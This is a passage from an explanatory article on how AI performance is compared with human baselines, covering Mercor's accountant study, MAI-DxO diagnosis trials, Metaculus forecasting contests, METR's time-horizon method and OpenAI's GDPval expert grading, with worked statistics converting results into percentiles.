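The accountants in the study also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. Someone who closes the same books every month knows which supplier always invoices late and whom to ask about a strange payment. In effect, Mercor compared Claude with accountants working alone on their first day in a new job. That comparison is useful to a firm that needs a temp for a week, but much less useful to one considering replacing its long-serving accountant. Humans can solve the full benchmark's tasks, since the people who wrote them also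 solved them. Mercor (2026) reports that the task writers were more than 40 accounting professionals with a median of 11 years' experience, over half of whom had worked at one of the four largest accounting firms.

Barton acknowledges most of these limits and writes that the results do not mean AI can replace accountants. Mercor still has a commercial interest in the result. Barton argues that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and Mercor supplies such experts. A headline about AI beating accountants also draws attention to Mercor's benchmarks, and the company had no commercial reason to look for a dozen stronger accountants before publishing the result.

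### Doctors and the cases they would refer

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

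The physicians who worked on the hard cases were primary-care doctors and general internists who could consult reference materials, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. The study did not include specialists, although specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such cases in practice.

An earlier version of the work shows how much working conditions may matter. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 primary care physicians and 4 hospital generalists in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored between 80% and 86%, depending on its settings.

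The human average on the journal's cases rose from 20% to 36% between the two studies, while the system's score hardly changed. Access to references probably explains part of the rise, but the studies may also have differed in their physicians and cases, so it is unclear how much the references helped. Both averages are well below the system's score, but a change of this size in the human average could greatly change the percentile of a system that scored only 50%.

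The choice of specialty matters even more. When a family doctor sees a patient with a rare cancer, the job is to suspect something serious and refer the patient to a specialist, who identifies the exact disease. A percentile among family doctors on these cases would mostly measure how well they do specialists' work. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual doctors or with hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists. A comparison with generalists is more relevant where patients can't see anyone else, and Nori and colleagues mention remote and under-resourced settings as the ones where AI might help most.

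The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the gap on them is smaller, at 33 points instead of 47. The natural comparison group for these would be emergency physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a different study, in which an OpenAI model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The two studies used different models, cases and definitions of a correct answer, so the gaps don't show which physicians were better, but they do show that the measured difference between AI and doctors in emergency medicine varies from study to study.

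These averages don't give a percentile, which also depends on how much doctors' scores vary. If individual scores on Microsoft's emergency cases follow a bell curve, the system is at the 99th percentile of these generalists with a standard deviation of 15 points, and at the 86th with a standard deviation of 30. The 2025 study comes closer because it reported the best physician's score. The system beat all 21 physicians, which would give a lower bound at the 87th percentile if they were a random sample of generalists working without references.

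News reports can quickly lose details about the comparison group. The headline of Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, includes the word "generalist", but the title that browsers display for the same page omits it.

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) compared an AI agent with more than 14,000 student runs of a medical simulation across four emergency scenarios. That sample is large enough to place the AI very precisely among medical students, but it doesn't show where the AI would rank among doctors. For comparison with doctors, the study had a benchmark from an expert emergency physician.

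### Forecasters in an open contest and in a team

Forecasting contests have one advantage over exams and case files. The events haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI with people in two quite different ways.

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* report that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, and that no AI had won before. The winner outscored every human entrant, but those entrants chose to take part, and an open field can include both dedicated forecasters and people who lose interest after a few questions. Where a contest rewards answering every question and updating often, it measures stamina as well as judgement, which gives AI systems an advantage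 because they don't get bored.

The winner is also the best of many AI entries. If 100 AI systems and 300 equally skilled people entered a contest, an AI would win a quarter of the time. AI systems would take both of the top two places only about 6% of the time, so a result like September's is some evidence that the best AI systems are very good. It is much weaker evidence of where a typical AI system would rank among the people.

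The other comparison used professional forecasters. In December 2026, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The questions ran from May to August. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

Combining forecasts makes a team more accurate than its typical member, because some individual errors cancel out. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the squared error of the mean of their forecasts is 55% of a typical member's. A single AI system that tied with such a team would be much more accurate than a typical professional.

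But the bots were also a team, and combining their forecasts may help them less. If similar training gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, their average forecast still has 82% of a typical bot's squared error. A tie between the teams would then mean that a typical bot was more accurate than a typical professional. If the bots' errors were less alike than the professionals', a tie would mean that a typical bot was less accurate. A percentile among professionals would require their individual scores, and with only ten professionals, even a bot that beat them all would have a lower bound at the 74th percentile.

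### Who takes part and who finishes

A person can hold the relevant licence or job title and still be a poor match for the tasks in a study. The accountants' licence, for example, also covers auditors and tax advisers, some of whom may never close a company's books. They would be as poorly suited to Mercor's study as a family doctor would be to a rare cancer case.

Suppose an AI scores 70 on month-end tasks. Accountants who do this work regularly average 65 and other accountants average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The AI is at the 69th percentile of the regulars and the 98th of the others. In a sample with equal numbers of each, it would be at the 83rd. That figure could be right for licensed accountants as a whole, but it would mislead a company whose accountants all do month-end work regularly.

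Dropout can change the comparison group after a study has begun. Suppose 20 accountants start and 15 finish, and the AI beats 12 of those 15, or 80%. For the original 20, the figure would be 60% if the AI would have lost to all five who left, and 85% if it would have beaten them all. People who find the tasks hard may give up, but the strongest participants may also leave for better-paid work. Researchers therefore can't assume that the missing scores were low, but they can easily report the whole range.

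Partly finished work causes a similar problem. Nori and colleagues asked their physicians to complete as many of 56 cases as they could, and they completed 36 on average. Each physician got the cases in a different random order. If everyone had started with the same case and stopped when they got tired, only the most persistent would have had scores on the later cases.

### Effort and unfamiliar tools

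At 11.8 minutes each, 36 cases take about seven hours. The physicians could take as long as they liked on each case, but they had little incentive to spend an hour on one, because they were asked to finish as many as possible and never found out whether their diagnoses were right. With a real patient this sick, a doctor might think about the case overnight or phone a colleague.

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a more extreme example, a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on Reddit. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. Collins found that the physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One physician answered a question about arm pain when sneezing with little more than "no". The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, so their answers are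 weak evidence of how they treat their own patients.

Collins doesn't conclude that the comparison was unfair. People often judge AI against an imaginary doctor with excellent knowledge and endless patience, but real patients get whatever a real doctor has time for, and a mediocre AI can improve on that. This is a good argument when the human data come from the setting where people would use the AI. Curt answers on Reddit are a fair baseline for an AI that answers questions there, but they don't support a percentile among physicians at work.

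Unfamiliar tools can lower human scores for reasons unrelated to job skill. In a study by Nori and colleagues, physicians couldn't see or examine a patient. They typed questions into a chat window, and a language model with access to the case file answered. The AI system worked through the same exchange of text, which is how language models normally work. The physicians were new to working this way, so the identical interface didn't necessarily make the comparison fair.

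Researchers can easily check whether an unfamiliar interface caused some of the errors. If physicians' accuracy rises over their first ten cases, some of their early errors came from learning the interface. The random order of cases helps because otherwise the later cases might just be easier. A few practice cases would reduce the problem, and so would letting accountants work in their usual software. The same concerns apply to the people whom METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays to attempt its tasks.

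### Whether people may use AI

Nori and colleagues banned search engines partly because physicians could have found the journal's cases online, and partly because some search engines show AI-written answers. They wanted to measure what the physicians could do on their own, but acknowledged that doctors at work can consult textbooks, colleagues and even language models. As more people use AI at work, a baseline measured without it represents fewer workers.

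Letting the comparison group use AI creates a different problem, because the baseline then rises with each new model. In Mercor's results, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average of 37% in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. An accountant who handed in one of these models' answers unchanged would have got about the same score as the model. A baseline of "accountants with AI" therefore means little without the name of the model and the date.

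Giving the comparison group an AI assistant can substantially lower the tested AI's percentile, even if the assistant is an older model. Suppose accountants average 60 points on their own, with a standard deviation of 12. A new AI that scores 80 is at the 95th percentile. If an older assistant raises the accountants' average to 74 and narrows the standard deviation to 8, because it helps the weakest accountants most, the same score puts the new AI at the 77th percentile.

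When people can use the model being tested, its percentile mostly measures what they add to it. Suppose 60 of 100 accountants submit the model's answers unchanged, 25 improve on them and 15 make them worse. Counting ties as half, the model is at the 45th percentile (15 + 30). It would rank similarly whether it was excellent or poor, as long as people copied it equally often. Such a study can help an employer decide whether to keep people involved. Mercor originally planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but had to give up that plan because the models scored 100% alone, which left no room for improvement.

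A baseline of people working without AI is easier to interpret when tracking progress over several years, because it stays roughly fixed. OpenAI's safety framework does something similar when it compares models with its researchers as they worked in 2024. A business choosing between an AI system and its current staff needs a baseline of people working with whatever tools the staff use now. Researchers with the resources should measure both, using different people or different tasks in each condition so that nobody has already seen the answers.

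A ban on AI use is also hard to enforce when people work from home. If a few participants secretly use a strong model, they raise the human baseline and make the AI's percentile look lower than it is. Researchers can sometimes tell from the scores how common this was. In Mercor's study, anyone who had pasted the files into a leading model would probably have scored close to 100%, but no accountant scored above about 90% on any task. On harder tasks, where models also make mistakes, secret use would be much more difficult to spot.

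## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

METR times its human testers to measure how hard each task is, and doesn't rank the AI against them as the studies of accountants and doctors do. It then reports the AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the AI completes successfully about half the time. AI systems usually finish much faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for four hours.

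### From timed attempts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

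The method has four steps:

1. People attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (for n times, the nth root of their product).
2. The AI attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's success rate. The predicted rate on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
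4. The value of h that fits best is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives exactly one half when t equals h.

Suppose four engineers try a task. Three succeed, in 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and the fourth gives up after two hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is ∛(15 × 30 × 60) = 30 minutes, so this is a 30-minute task. Now suppose an AI passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so on a logistic curve, even odds lie halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes. The AI's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

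METR chose the geometric mean because people's completion times have a long tail of slow attempts, and because it predicted AI success better than the arithmetic mean. Using the arithmetic mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25% on average, according to a January 2026 METR note.

An AI with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is closer to always passing half of them and always failing the rest than to having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, an AI would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

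### The testers and their pay

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks longer than a minute, the testers were outside contractors with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

METR paid testers for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. Testers could give up early, and because of the bonuses, someone who was stuck could earn more by making a quick guess or moving on to a more promising task.

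METR determined completion times differently for two groups of tasks. On seven machine-learning research problems, testers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and could use AI tools. METR counted each problem as an eight-hour task and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it. For the tasks that take seconds, METR's staff used a web page that timed only how long they took to read and answer each question.

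The tasks need little background knowledge, so the times are those of a skilled person who is new to the project. On real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' results on these problems were consistent with their horizons if task length was measured by the contractors' times. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. Mercor's accountants had the same disadvantage as the contractors because they were new to the company.

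### Failed attempts

Testers often failed, and METR left their failed attempts out when it calculated task lengths. On the main set of longer tasks, 286 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues give the total number of attempts as about 460 in one place and 558 in another.

One reason was cost, because estimating how people's chance of success rises with time would have taken far more attempts at each task. The other was that many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI. Some testers lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others quit for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption.

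Leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter. If the fourth engineer in the example had kept going and succeeded, they would have taken at least two hours, and the task's length would rise from 30 minutes to at least 42. If every task grew by the same proportion, the AI's horizon would rise from 2 hours to about 2 hours 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

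METR's second reason is only partly convincing. A contractor who quits out of boredom reveals little about the task, but one who works hard for six hours and fails shows that the task is difficult. All of the AI's failures, by contrast, count against it, whatever their cause.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the curve to the testers' success rate instead of the AI's, which gave the testers a horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, since testers could be paid for that long on a task. They consider the result artificially low because so many testers gave up or guessed. The testers were contractors who could abandon a task without much loss, and an employee with a deadline would probably do better.

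*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defends using the testers' success rates anyway, arguing that imperfect human results are a better comparison for AI than a fixed 50% success rate, which people may not reach on long tasks either. On METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, longer than the testers'. But the testers' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks of over 4.5 hours. This crossover point had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

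Comparing success rates at each task length is a good idea, but that growth rate is fragile because, as an AI's curve becomes nearly parallel to the testers' curve, a tiny change in either one moves the point where they cross a long way. The testers' curve also depends on how many of them gave up. The same comparison with testers who had good reason to persist would be much more informative.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

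In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much AI time horizons depend on the human completion times. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 to 23 hours. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

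The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, this year's horizons and last year's are too short by the same factor, and the growth rate between them is unchanged.

An error that affects only long tasks would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger testers took on the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks are too short for a typical tester, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR also lacks measured times for most of its longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of all 228 tasks, so the lengths of those tasks come from an expert's judgement.

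Another bias works in the opposite direction. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual testers' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks that look longest have overestimated lengths. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut would roughly cancel the increase from counting failed attempts, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on that.

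The estimated time horizon also depends on the slope of the fitted curve. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. This happened because failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private also reduced the estimate, to about 7 hours.

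Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted AI results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did.

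Part of the explanation may be how people spend those minutes. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of the difference between a 5-minute task and a 15-minute one may therefore be time spent on those steps. The flat stretch mostly affects estimates for older models such as GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks added later could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one.

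Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's January note reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a two-hour software horizon would correspond to one to three minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, states that its horizons summarize one benchmark and depend on the choice of human baseline.

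Even a well-measured trend is a weak basis for forecasting. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, four reasonable growth curves fit the existing results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The old tasks stopped at about 30 hours of human time. The new set of tasks includes some that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

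Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When Kwa and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons grow a little over threefold in a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the newer one.

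Growth this fast makes errors in the human times less important to the overall trend. An increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours is 48-fold, far more than the factor of 2.3 between one tester and another. At the current pace, an error by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

The choice of reference population matters more. Contractors' and maintainers' working times differ by a factor of 5 to 18, which corresponds to 8 to 15 months of AI progress at the same pace. A rule that halted AI development at a two-month horizon, like the one proposed to replace OpenAI's threshold, could take effect more than a year earlier or later depending on whose working time it used.

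Measured times are also starting to take too long to collect. If four people each spend a 40-hour week on a task, timing it takes 160 hours, and sixteen such tasks would take as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study. As horizons grow, METR will probably have to rely more on estimates, which can't show how much people differ or how many of them would fail.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement, which no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit a common explanation of recent progress, that developers have trained models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. The same training could make models look better on METR's automatically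 scored tasks than they would be in ordinary work.

The judgement tasks are a useful addition, but they don't yet show how far behind the models are. If METR's staff would also reject nine out of ten test designs by professional researchers, a model with no successes might not be much worse than a typical researcher, but if they would accept most of those designs, the gap is large. Similarly, a model described as "worse than people" could rank at the 40th percentile or below everyone.

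### From task lengths to a ranking of workers

METR's January note describes the time horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive measure of AI capability, and treats its long-run growth rate as more important than any single model's figure. The reanalyses support that view. Human completion time predicts fairly well which software tasks an AI can do, and the horizon has grown too much for any plausible error in the human times to explain the increase.

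An AI's time horizon doesn't determine its percentile among workers, because METR's method uses the average time of the people who succeed and ignores how many fail. An AI that passes half of all eight-hour tasks has an eight-hour horizon, however many engineers would pass them. If 95% of engineers would pass a task of that length, given enough time, the AI is worse than nearly all of them at such work, but if only 30% would, it is better than most.

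The horizon also leaves out the AI's speed and the quality of its work. An AI that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same pass as one that takes two days, and a brilliant solution counts the same as one that barely passes.

Differences in speed between testers don't show how an AI ranks against them. METR's estimate of the spread implies that a tester faster than 90% of the others takes about 37% of the typical time, if speed is a stable trait and not partly luck. A two-hour horizon is then 44 minutes of that tester's time. But this conversion doesn't show how long a task the tester can complete. The tester might succeed at most week-long tasks, in which case the AI is far behind.

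To rank an AI among engineers, researchers would need individual results from a representative sample of a stated population of engineers. Each engineer would have to attempt many tasks, assigned at random so that the strongest engineers don't end up with the hardest ones. The records would have to include every failure and how long the engineer worked before stopping, and the pay would have to make persistence worthwhile. Researchers could then fit a curve for each engineer, as METR does for each AI, and count how many engineers have a shorter time horizon than the AI.

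This might cost less than it sounds. Attempts in the original study averaged about three hours, so 50 engineers doing 20 tasks each would need about 3,000 hours, not much more than METR has already paid for. An AI would have to outrank at least 49 of the 50 to show with 95% confidence that it is above the 90th percentile, by the sampling formulas given earlier. Twenty pass-or-fail results would give only a rough estimate of each engineer's horizon, so luck would still affect the ranking. Some of the data may already exist, since METR could link its past attempts to the people who made them. ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to check whether stronger testers took the harder tasks, and the same data could show how much individual testers differ.

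## Blind expert comparison of AI and human work

Computer programs can score most of METR's tasks, but they can't reliably judge a sales presentation or a legal memo. For work like this, researchers can give an expert two finished pieces, one by a person and one by an AI, and ask which is better without saying which is which. The AI's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A win rate resembles a percentile in that both describe how often the AI comes out ahead of people, but an AI that wins 70% of comparisons may outperform far more than 70% of workers.

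### How GDPval works

OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark around blind expert comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital.

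Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, at least 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's finished work. In one, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, monitor and amplifier, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The experts estimated that the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

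OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, five per occupation, and had experts working in each task's occupation grade the AI work. The graders read the request and its files, then ranked the pieces of work, which were unlabelled. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in the paper. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

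### Where the test stands in late 2026

Scores rose quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's next two big launches included no newer figure of this kind. In July, *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported scores from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and in September the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* did not include GDPval.

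TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, since OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The reason may simply be that expert grading is expensive and that a test on which models already win or tie 85% of the time has little room left to show progress.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares AI models only with each other, so its ratings don't show what percentile a model would reach among human workers. It uses Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, though the next two models were within the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, its 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means winning about 82% of comparisons between the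 two.

OpenAI's economists still use the original test. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, compares gains on GDPval with growth in business use of the company's most capable models. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few types, the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.7, so the result is weak evidence that the test predicts what businesses find useful.

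### The experts, the instructions and the blinding

The 2025 paper described the best models as approaching industry experts in quality. That is a reasonable summary, but it gives no percentile, mainly because nobody knows how these experts ranked within their occupations.

The experts had an average of 14 years' experience, and Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about 10% of applicants. This acceptance rate doesn't mean the experts were in the top 10% of their occupations, because most rejected applicants lacked the required experience, and OpenAI selected on CVs, interviews and a quiz without measuring job performance. The experts also needed a record of promotions and management responsibilities. They are probably better than average, but a manager may not have drawn up a stage plan or a first draft of a contract for years.

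The instructions were also unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled especially to work out the context. But the human work came from experts who already knew the context, so the experiment doesn't show how well a worker would have done with the same short instructions.

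The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes included its own name. A grader who recognises AI work might score it lower out of dislike for AI, or higher out of admiration. Researchers could ask graders to guess which piece is the AI's, but even if the AI lost more often when they guessed correctly, that wouldn't prove prejudice, because bad AI work is also easier to spot. Putting both pieces into the same plain template would be a better check, except where appearance is part of the job.

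A win rate also counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed the work GPT-5 had lost with, they rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. Much of the rest was usable but weaker than the human's work.

### From a win rate to a percentile

A simple model links the two measures. Suppose workers' average quality across the job's tasks follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the AI's average quality is a, its percentile is Φ(a), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

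Other things affect a single comparison. The task may suit the worker or the AI unusually well, either may do better or worse than usual, and the grader may misjudge the result. Let v be the combined variance from all these sources. In a random comparison, the AI's apparent lead has an average of a and a variance of 1 + v. The AI wins when this lead is above zero, so:

win rate = Φ(a / √(1 + v))

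Solving for the percentile gives:

percentile = Φ(√(1 + v) × Φ⁻¹(win rate))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so a win rate of 70% gives 0.52. If v is 2, multiplying by √3 gives 0.91 standard deviations, which is the 82nd percentile. This is the same correction for luck as in the earlier section on samples, with a reliability of 1/(1 + v), or one third in this example.

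| Win rate | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th | 50th | 50th | 50th |
| 60% | 60th | 64th | 67th | 71st |
| 70% | 70th | 77th | 82nd | 88th |
| 80% | 80th | 88th | 93rd | 97th |
| 90% | 90th | 97th | 99th | above 99th |

The extra variation moves the win rate closer to 50%. When v is 2, a system at the 90th percentile wins 77% of comparisons, and one at the 99th wins 91%.

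If workers differ little in quality, a small lead can mean a high percentile. With v at 99, an AI that wins 55% of comparisons is at the 90th percentile. An employer would hardly notice the difference, so a study should report the win rate alongside the percentile.

The formula assumes, among other things, that the human work comes from a random sample of the reference population, and GDPval clearly breaks at least that assumption. If OpenAI's experts score half a standard deviation above the average for their occupations, with the same spread, a system at the 82nd percentile of experts is at the 92nd percentile of the occupation.

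The formula also assumes that graders are neutral between people and AI on average, and that the other variation follows a bell curve and is equally large for every worker. AI failures may not follow that pattern. A system that beats every worker on 70% of tasks but can't open the files for the other 30% would have a win rate of 70%. With v at 2, the formula would put it at the 82nd percentile, though no firm would rank an employee that highly for handing in nothing on 30% of assignments, however good the rest were.

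### Ties and a single human sample

OpenAI's headline figure counts a tie as a full win. Suppose an AI and a group of experts are equally good, and graders call 20% of comparisons a tie. Each side wins 40%, so the AI scores 60% if ties count as wins and 40% if only wins count. On either measure, a score of 50% means the two are equally good only if there are no ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows both measures.

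Counting each tie as half a win fixes this. For GPT-5.5, the correction could be large, but OpenAI's launch table doesn't separate wins from ties. If v is 2, 84.9% corresponds to the 96th percentile of the experts with no ties, the 93rd if 10% of comparisons were ties, and the 82nd if 30% were.

A bigger difficulty is that each task has only one piece of human work. When that piece is excellent, its author may be an excellent worker, or the task may have suited that person. Distinguishing between these explanations requires several workers on each task and several tasks for each worker. Without such data nobody can estimate v, so a v of 2 is only an example. The table above shows how much the results depend on v.

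The results are also less precise than they would be with 1,980 independent comparisons per model, because the nine comparisons on each task all use the same piece of human work. If the expert who produced it did worse than usual, the AI may win all nine. Each occupation has only five public tasks. Even if an AI clearly won all five, the 95% lower bound on its win rate would be 55%, assuming the five were a random sample of such comparisons.

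### How far graders agree

In the 2025 study, two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, built from GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5% below the human level, but these raw figures leave out a lot.

Patwardhan and colleagues give partial credit when measuring agreement between graders. They score a loss for the AI as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one expert prefers the AI's work and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5.

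Some of the agreement is also due to chance, especially when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won about an eighth of its comparisons in the paper's cost analysis. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random an eighth of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

If chance alone would produce 55% agreement across all the models, the experts achieved 35% of the possible agreement beyond chance and the automated grader achieved 24%, about a third less. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that standard statistics such as kappa suit their three-level scores less well, but weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near agreement and still correct for chance.

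Raw agreement also doesn't measure whether the disagreements favour one side. Suppose experts prefer the AI in 50 out of 100 comparisons, and an automated grader agrees with them on 66. The grader would still give the AI a 50% win rate if the 34 disagreements were evenly split, but an 84% win rate if they all favoured the AI. OpenAI's grader agreed least with experts on work by the company's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite research showing that models often favour their own output. They recommend human graders and offer the automated one as a cheaper substitute. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that need internet access or programming languages other than Python.

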